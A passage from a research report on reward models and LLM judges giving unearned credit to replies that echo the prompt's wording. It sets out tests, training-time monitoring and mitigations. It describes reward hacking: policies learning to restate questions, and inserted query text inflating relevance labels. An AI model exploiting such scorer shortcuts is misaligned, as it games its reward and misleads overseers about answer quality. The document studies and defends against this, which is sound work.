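The echo adds 0.6 to the score of a reply that doesn't answer the question and 0.2 to the score of one that does. The second gain may be smaller only because the scale stops at 3. Without the echo, answering the question adds 2.1, so the 0.6 gain is almost 30% of the gain from answering. That ratio is useful for comparing reward models, whose scores have no common unit.

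Both inserted sentences have 12 words, so length cannot explain the difference between the columns. This control matters because raters often favor longer text. In the human votes that *JudgeSense* (2026) drew on, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons.

The neutral sentence is off topic, and a scorer might mark it down for that. A third sentence can separate the topic from the words: "Getting the timing right matters when you cook these in hot water." It also has 12 words and is on topic, but it shares no content words with the question. If it scores as well as the echo, the scorer is rewarding the subject rather than the wording.

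The test should also vary where the sentence is inserted, since position affects how easily some scorers, such as Tamber and Lin's Llama judge, are misled.

Yu and colleagues' insertion test is the closest to this design, but it included neither an answer that used the query's words nor a neutral sentence. They also started with passages that the judge had already rejected, so the labels could only stay the same or rise. As *JudgeSense* points out, a judge can give different labels to an identical prompt, so some of those labels might have risen on a second grading without any edit. This inconsistency can't plausibly explain why Gemma gave most passages a 3 after the query was inserted, but it could account for a small effect. Inserting a neutral sentence into the same passages would show how large that effect could be.

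### Checking the edits

Inserting a fixed sentence doesn't change the rest of the text, but working the prompt's words in naturally usually takes a language model, which may change other things as well. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites. In one test, they added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made an opening vowel appear to lower the reward. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites lack typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

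Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions. But adding a restatement makes a text longer, and removing it makes the text shorter. Rewriting twice would not remove that difference, so an experimenter still has to match the lengths.

The edit must not add or remove information, and automatic checks only partly ensure this. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models on edited responses, keeps an edit only if it shares at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, where it must also retain every number. This check would catch a rewrite that lost most of the text, but not an echoing sentence that happened to include the answer.

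People can catch that. For *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, a reviewer read 100 edited texts that a language model had approved. The correct label still applied to 94 of them, and the edit had removed the intended feature from 98. A 6% label error rate may be acceptable when the measured effect is large, but not when the effect is 5 points.

Human checkers may also be swayed by echoed words, so asking them whether each version "seems relevant" is risky. It is safer to have them write down the answer they found in each version. If a checker can write "ten minutes" after reading the edited version but not the original, the edit added information.

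### A worked example

Suppose a judge grades 200 non-relevant passages, first as they are and then with an added sentence that echoes the user's wording. It labels 10 of them relevant before the edit and 34 after. The table shows what happened to each passage.

| | Not relevant after | Relevant after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant before | 164 | 26 | 190 |
| Relevant before | 2 | 8 | 10 |
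| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The false-positive rate rises from 5% to 17%, or 12 points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the rise. It ignores the 172 passages whose labels stayed the same, because they carry no information about the direction of change. If the edit made no difference, the other 28 labels should be about equally likely to move up or down. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

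(26 − 2)² / (26 + 2) = 576 / 28 ≈ 20.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If each of the 28 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in a million. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 17 points.

So adding the sentence almost certainly raised the labels, but the test does not show that the echoed words were responsible. If the judge labels 16 of the passages relevant when they contain the neutral sentence instead, the echo accounts for 18 of the 34 relevant labels, or 9 percentage points. McNemar's test should compare the echoing version with the neutral one. The edits also must not supply an answer. If 6% of them did so by accident, as many as 12 of the new labels could be correct.

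The test also assumes that the passages are independent. If the 200 passages come from only 20 queries, and three of those queries produce most of the upward changes, 20.6 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. One remedy is to repeatedly draw whole queries at random, with replacement, and recalculate the rise for each draw. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select training data, resamples prompts in this way.

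A small sample can easily miss a small effect. If 6 labels move up and 2 move down, the statistic is only 2, even though the false-positive rate has risen by 2 points. At the same rates, 1,000 passages would give 30 moves up and 10 down, and a statistic of 10. An effect of that size could matter for a reward model, because training can greatly amplify a slight preference.

An average change of zero does not prove that a scorer ignores the echo. If 14 labels went up and 14 went down, the average rise and the statistic would both be 0. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a reward model is free of a bias only if changing the irrelevant feature leaves every response's score unchanged.

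### Comparing the scorer with people

Recent audits have used edited pairs to test features related to echoing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied Reber and colleagues' double rewriting to five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, three people then voted on each of 100 pairs.

A model's strong preference for a feature is not always a mistake, because people may share it. Models strongly preferred structured responses, but the reward models disagreed with the majority of human votes on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked structure too. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half. Across the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. An audit of echoing could also compare a scorer's choices with human votes, though it would miss any unearned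 credit that people give as well.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy by adding a correct or incorrect answer to the user's message and recording how often each model preferred the correct response. All five significantly favored agreeing with the user. Replies that agree with the user may also repeat more of the user's words, so a test for echoing would also need replies that repeat those words while disagreeing.

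### Rewording the prompt

The paraphrase swap rewords the prompt and keeps the response the same. Suppose the egg question becomes "What is the cooking time for a big hen's egg in hot water?" The reply "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil" contains all four content words of the original question but only one of the seven in the new one. If the score falls, the reply's length, grammar and information cannot be the reason, because the reply has not changed.

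The new prompt could still be the reason, because a reward model may score every reply to one prompt higher than every reply to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explain that Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent this, since it uses only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of those scores doesn't change which reply wins.

Crossing two prompts with two replies removes the shift. Let e be a reply that echoes the original prompt x, and e′ a similar reply that echoes the reworded prompt x′. Then

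wording effect = ½ × { [J(x, e) + J(x′, e′)] − [J(x, e′) + J(x′, e)] }

Each prompt and each reply appears once in the matched pairs and once in the mismatched pairs, so the effects of a prompt that gets high scores with either reply, or of a better-written reply, cancel out. If the matched pairs score 1.4 and 1.3 and the mismatched pairs score 1.0 and 0.9, matching the user's wording raises the score by an average of 0.4.

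Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the simpler version of the swap on seven reward models. They scored each response in a standard set under three rewordings of its prompt, written by Qwen3-8B. The rewording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores, or typical changes of about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Pairing a response with an unrelated prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

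These results suggest that current reward models respond mainly to the task rather than its exact wording. They are weaker evidence about echoing, because the responses were ordinary and many may have shared about as many words with the new prompt as with the old one. The rewordings were also imperfect. A larger model judged that 90% of them preserved the task, and 50 of the 519 prompts, mostly longer ones, had no usable rewording.

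The same study tried wrong prompts that were related to the right one but asked for something else. For six of the seven models, the penalty was 29% to 48% smaller than with unrelated prompts. A response on the right subject can therefore get some credit without doing the task. But related prompts share both subject and vocabulary, so this result doesn't show which of the two reduced the penalty.

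Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, reworded the prompt and both responses. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". A reward model they had trained in the usual way then picked the better response 5 to 12 percentage points less often, depending on the type of task. This shows that wording matters, but because the prompt and responses both changed, it doesn't show whether the match between them matters.

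*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reverses the swap by keeping the prompt fixed and having GPT-4o reword the most influential parts of the responses until the reward model changes its preference. Because the method searches for a failure, it cannot measure how common failures are. Counting how often the decisive edits removed a word that came from the prompt could still help explain them.

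A test of an LLM judge should change only the user's prompt. Rewording the judge's instructions tests something else, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that fully rephrased instructions amount to a new measuring instrument.

### Following echoing through training

To check whether a policy is learning to echo during training, developers can track how much its responses overlap with the prompt across checkpoints, alongside scores from a judge not used in training. That judge should first pass the two-by-two test, or it may have the same bias as the training scorer.

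| Overlap | Training reward | Independent score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Learned echoing, or another shortcut that also raises overlap |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Better answers that happen to share more words |
| Flat | Rises | Flat or falls | A shortcut other than echoing |

Length can produce the first pattern without any echoing. Suppose each sentence of a reply has a 20% chance of containing any given content word from the prompt. A three-sentence reply then contains about 49% of those words on average, and a ten-sentence reply about 89%. Longer replies can also raise the training reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics, and that longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria. Measuring overlap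 only in the first 30 words of each reply, where a restated question usually appears, removes most of this problem.

The effect of topic is harder to remove, because a policy that learns to stay on topic will also use more of the prompt's words. Developers can apply the paraphrase swap to the policy by giving it two wordings of the same request and measuring each reply's overlap with the wording it received and with the other wording. Overlap with both should rise if the policy is only learning to stay on topic, but mainly with the wording it received if the policy is learning to echo.

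Better instruction following can also look like echoing. When users ask for a particular word, a quotation or a restatement, a policy that learns to comply will repeat more of the prompt, so the monitoring set should leave out such requests. For the remaining prompts, developers can delete the opening restatement from the reply and score the reply again. If the training reward falls but the independent score doesn't, the restatement was probably raising the reward without improving the reply.

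*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) used a similar comparison to trace a different habit. One policy ended 133 of 541 replies with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training. Its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose by 12 points when the checker also accepted replies that passed once their first line, last line or text emphasis was removed. Much of the failure therefore came from what the policy had added around its answers.

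Measuring both the habit and the reward it earns makes a false alarm less likely. Wang and colleagues required both to rise before they dated the start of exploitation. They could measure the extra reward directly because they had planted the bonus. In ordinary training, the gap between the training reward and the independent score has to serve as a proxy. That gap may widen for reasons unrelated to echoing, such as a disagreement about tone, so the count of the habit matters more.

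The usual repetition monitors would not be enough to detect echoed words. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's repetition score was 11.51 before training and 13.58 after one kind of rubric training, but that score counts phrases repeated within the model's own text. A reply that restates the user's question once, word for word, could leave it unchanged.

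## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

Developers can reduce echoing or its effect by changing the judge's instructions, the text the judge reads, the reward model, the policy's training, or the human labels. Researchers designed most of the methods below for other problems, such as a preference for long answers, and have tested only a few of them on echoing.

### Splitting a judgment into criteria

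The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. In Alaofi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 labelled less nonsense text as relevant when asked to give reasons or rate usefulness, although the usefulness prompt slightly lowered its agreement with the assessors. Both prompts also require longer outputs, so each label costs more.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, go further and have the judge grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, in separate requests:

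- exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query
- topicality: whether its subject matches the entire query rather than one word in it
- coverage: how much of it is about the query and related topics
- contextual fit: whether it gives relevant background

A fifth request turns the four grades into a relevance label. A separate grade for exactness should help with echoing, because a passage that restates the egg question without giving a time deserves a 0 for exactness. But it can still score well on the other three criteria. In one version, Farzi and Dietz add up the grades, and a total of 7 to 9 becomes a label of 2. A page that discusses the importance of egg timing at length could get 0 for exactness, 3 for topicality, 3 for coverage and 1 for contextual fit, and its total of 7 would make it count as relevant.

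With Llama 3 8B, the version with the fifth request ranked search systems almost exactly as human labels did, with a correlation of 0.99, but its individual labels were far too high. The published counts imply that it gave a 2 or 3 to 1,612 (50%) of the 3,227 passages that assessors had rejected. It was also about 5.4 times slower than UMBRELA's single prompt. Leaving out exactness changed the ranking correlation by less than 0.01 on each of three test collections, so a high ranking correlation is little evidence that a judge checks for an answer.

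Unlike Farzi and Dietz, Vo and colleagues inserted queries into passages. They report more false positives with both UMBRELA's prompt and the four criteria, but their published rates combine the two prompts, so it is unclear whether the criteria helped.

### Scoring concepts and requiring evidence

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trained a language model with rubrics and told the judge to "Score CONCEPTS, not exact terms," so a response can meet a criterion about the "surface-area-to-volume ratio" by explaining that smaller objects have proportionally more surface. Another rule forbids credit for concepts that the judge would have to fill in, which should keep a restated question from counting as an answer. Zhang and colleagues never compared the judge with and without these rules, so the rules' effect on echoing is unknown.

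The same project also wrote the expected answer into the criteria where possible. For example, a judge knows what to look for when the criterion is "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", but has to supply the science when it is "Provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing", and might then pass a confident restatement. Four other judges agreed more closely with Claude Sonnet 4 on criteria that included the answer (average kappa 0.72) than on criteria that didn't (0.61), though only 59 of the 5,386 judgments involved the latter.

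Precise criteria require someone, or a stronger model, to supply the answer. They can also reject other valid answers. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine ways a rubric can fail, including rigid criteria and criteria that are easy to exploit. They planted eight of these faults in expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time. A simple classifier based on 17 measurements of the rubric identified 75.0% of the planted faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which a developer checking a new rubric would not have.

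*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges give credit for missing content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, which the patient had already suggested, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

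In a test of this problem, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that a judge had credited, deleting whatever the criterion required and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore had surprisingly little influence on the verdicts.

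Their remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. If a judge gives the egg restatement 0.8 for satisfaction but 0 for content, the criterion's score is 0, whereas an average would be above 0. They also state in the prompt that topical overlap does not establish that a response meets a criterion.

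Removing both these evidence checks and a limit on rewards for unsupported claims lowered the trained models' scores by 1.22 points on a medical benchmark and 2.59 on a dental one. Each result comes from a single training run, and neither isolates the effect of the instruction about overlap.

Fan and Yoon also gave each response to a small language model, which had to answer multiple-choice questions using only that response. For training, they kept the questions that the model got wrong without the response. Restating the egg question would not help the model choose between four, seven and ten minutes, so it would earn nothing on this part of the reward. The drawback is that the questions have to be written and checked, which requires reference answers.

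### Filtering the judge's input

Another option is to have a language model remove inserted text before the passage goes to the judge. The table gives Vo and colleagues' false-positive rates for passages with the English query inserted.

| Judge | Original passages | Query inserted | Query inserted, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 29% |

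By these figures, filtering seems to have removed all of the increase for GPT-OSS-20B and three quarters of it for Qwen3-32B. The paper also gives lower baselines of 19% and 23%. Measured from those, the reduction was three quarters of the increase for GPT-OSS-20B and 60% for Qwen3-32B.

Filtering requires an extra model call for every passage, and Vo and colleagues found that it sometimes removed legitimate text. An FAQ page, for example, may properly use the searcher's exact question as a heading.

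### Training a reward model on matched pairs

Developers can train a reward model on pairs of responses that give the same answer, but where one adds an echoing sentence and the other a neutral sentence of the same length. They label these pairs as ties. They should also include pairs that match an echoing non-answer with a plain answer, and label the plain answer as better, so that the model still learns to use the question.

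If Δ is the echoing response's lead in reward, a common loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ × [ ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ) ]

Training lowers this loss by moving Δ toward 0, where the loss is at its minimum, 0.693. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 1.127, so training pushes strongly to reduce the lead. A lead of 0.405, equivalent to winning 60% of comparisons, gives 0.714, barely above the minimum. Ties are therefore better at removing large preferences than small ones, although a small preference can still change a policy considerably.

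No published study seems to have trained a reward model on pairs like these. The closest method is Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also matches pairs of responses with an unrelated question and labels them ties, because neither answers it.

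With Gemma 2 9B as the base model and Bradley-Terry training, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy on safety rose from 69.3% to 84.1%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.3% to 96.3%. A version that compares two responses directly did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which include paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

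Those gains may not carry over to echoing. When a response that repeats the egg question is moved to a prompt about bicycle brakes, it no longer echoes the prompt. The ties could make the reward model favor restatements less as a style, but they don't train it to ignore words that match the current prompt.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried training on pairs that keep the original question and label a response and its paraphrase as a tie. They warn that a paraphrase may change the content. If it loses a fact, the tie label trains the model to ignore a real difference. Pairs made for echoing could have the same problem, so someone would have to check them.

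### Adjusting the reward for overlap

A developer who doesn't want to retrain the reward model can estimate how reward varies with overlap and subtract the predicted part:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − g(o)

Here o is the response's overlap with the prompt, and g(o) is the average extra reward for responses with that much overlap. But good answers also tend to share words with the question.

In the earlier example of a perfect scorer, the question's words appeared in 40 of 50 answers and 10 of 50 non-answers. If answers score 2 and non-answers 0, texts with the words average 1.6 and texts without them 0.4, so the adjustment subtracts 1.2 from every text with the words. An answer that uses them drops from 2 to 0.8, although the scorer gave no unearned credit. Estimating the adjustment from edited copies of the same response would avoid this error, but an echo may affect the scores of answers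 and non-answers differently, so a single correction may not fit both.

Shinoda and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment for length. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the adjustment raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy pairs, where the better response is more elaborate. Overall accuracy was 71.3% both with and without the adjustment, which had mostly replaced errors in favor of long responses with errors against them.

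Their own method targets overlap along with four other features. It finds neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks each feature and fixes them at their median values. This barely changed how often the reward models chose the response with more overlap. The rate went from 55.5% to 56.0% for GRM and from 54.6% to 54.2% for FsfairX. The models may have given little unearned credit for overlap in the first place.

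Shinoda and colleagues found that the neurons that tracked overlap in FsfairX were not concentrated in the early layers, unlike in most of the cases they examined. They suggest that this may be because FsfairX's training data included summarization, where good responses naturally share many words with the prompt. If so, a correction that works for chat might make the model worse at judging summaries.

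*BiasReducer* edits a reward model's last step, which usually multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights. It finds the direction in which those features change with an attribute such as length, and reduces the weights along that direction. It picks the edit strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a set limit. Combining several such edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. Developers could add echoing as an attribute by supplying rewrites that echo the user's wording to different degrees.

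Other methods make the separation during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors that shouldn't, such as length and style. Overlap with the user's wording is harder to assign to either group, because it is partly a real sign of relevance.

### Averaging over reworded prompts

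Scoring a response under several wordings of the prompt makes it less profitable to copy any one of them. For wordings x₁ to xₙ, the score is

average reward = (1/n) × Σ r(xᵢ, y)

Suppose echoing the prompt's words adds 0.4 to a reply's score. Averaging the score over the original prompt and three rewordings that share none of the echoed words reduces the gain to 0.1. All candidate replies must be scored under the same wordings, because a reward model may score every reply higher under one of them.

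The main drawback is that averaging takes four times as many scoring calls. The method also depends on rewording the prompt without changing the request, and some terms can't be replaced. Every good rewording of a question about warfarin contains "warfarin", so a reply that repeats the name keeps whatever credit the scorer gives for it. The paraphrase swap can show in advance whether a reward model is sensitive enough to wording to justify the extra calls. No published study seems to have measured how much averaging reduces echoing.

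### Stronger judges and rubric dropout

Using a stronger judge during policy training can help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a strong judge wrongly awarded credit far less often than a weak one. But a stronger judge can cost much more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, because Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token.

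The extra expense doesn't always bring an improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with three different judges. On difficult prompts from Arena-Hard, the model scored 68.6 before training, 71.2 after training with Qwen3-235B, 71.9 with the much smaller Qwen3-32B and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be because the grading criteria already contained most of the information the judges needed, leaving less for a stronger judge to add.

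Rubric dropout, the less resource-intensive method from Yang and colleagues, randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all 16 responses to a prompt, so their rewards are comparable. Dropout is meant to reduce what a policy gains from a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion doesn't always count.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, then had the stronger judge grade responses to separate benchmarks. The table gives average scores from late in training (steps 400 to 600).

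| Model and benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout needs no extra judge calls and hardly changed the reward on the training task. It slowed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. In science, the 8B model without dropout peaked at 67.5 near step 200, well above the late average with dropout. Stopping training there would have worked better than using dropout, but finding the peak required regular grading by the expensive judge.

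Yang and colleagues did not measure echoing, and dropout may be poorly suited to reducing it. If a weak judge credits any response that stays on topic, restating the question can earn a little credit on many criteria, and it would still earn credit on the half that remain after dropout. The paper also tests grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which helps when several criteria repeat one requirement. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while group dropout does so about half the time. Group dropout would not help if staying on topic also earned credit on the remaining groups.

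### Instructions and checks for human labelers

Better human labels could reduce the problem in every scorer trained on them. Instructions can state that repeated words earn no credit by themselves, as ETS's guide does for copied essays. But a rule against repetition could lead labelers to mark down useful quotations. Asking labelers to write down the answer they found before they grade the text may be safer. A labeler who can write only "the boiling time matters" will notice that the passage gives no time. This takes longer, so labelers paid by the item would need more pay per item.

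Experts are most useful for technical queries, where Kinney and colleagues found that generalists often resorted to matching keywords. An assessor doesn't need special training to judge an answer about boiling eggs, so limiting expert review to technical queries would save money.

Quality checks can include passages that repeat the query without answering it. If a labeler wrongly accepts 20% of such passages, there is an 89% chance of catching at least one error with ten hidden examples. The checks should also include correct answers in different words, or labelers may learn to reject anything unfamiliar.

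People who check an LLM judge should record their own verdicts before seeing the judge's. Zhang and colleagues let annotators see the judges' labels and reasoning while checking 100 judgments, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of any of these steps on echoing. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project changed several of them at once.

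### What a penalty on overlap would punish

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for every word a response shares with the prompt, but this would also penalize responses in which those words are necessary.

| Prompt | Reply that repeats its words | Reply that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor advises it." | "Do not combine that painkiller with your blood thinner unless your doctor advises it." |
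| "Does the warranty cover water damage?" | "The warranty states: 'We do not cover water damage.'" | "Your guarantee excludes harm caused by moisture." |
| "Amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days." | "Amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days." | "The antibiotic, twice a day for a week." |

The replies in the last column are worse. "Painkiller" also covers acetaminophen, for which the advice is different. The customer can't check the actual terms from a paraphrase of the warranty. The last reply omits both the drug's name and the dose, so the physician can't tell whether the nurse heard them correctly.

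Suppose a scorer gives the first ibuprofen reply 3 points and the vaguer one 2.7, and a developer subtracts 0.5 times the share of the prompt's content words that appear in the reply. The first reply contains all three content words ("take", "ibuprofen" and "warfarin"), so it drops to 2.5. The second contains none and stays at 2.7. With β = 0.1, the best possible policy would multiply the odds of the vaguer reply by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, because of its 0.2 lead. Training could then push the model toward needless synonyms, such as "hen's egg" for "egg" or "orange cyprinids" for "goldfish".

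A narrower correction would remove the bonus for a restatement without penalizing every shared word. A separate model could read the reply with and without its restatement and answer questions about the content. If it did equally well both times, the scorer would grade the shorter version; otherwise, the scorer would grade the full reply. This would remove an empty introduction to "Ten minutes" but keep the drug names in the ibuprofen reply. The method would need at least two more model calls per reply and questions suited to the task. For the amoxicillin order, one question would have to be which dose the nurse heard, because a test for new facts alone would treat the whole confirmation as unnecessary.
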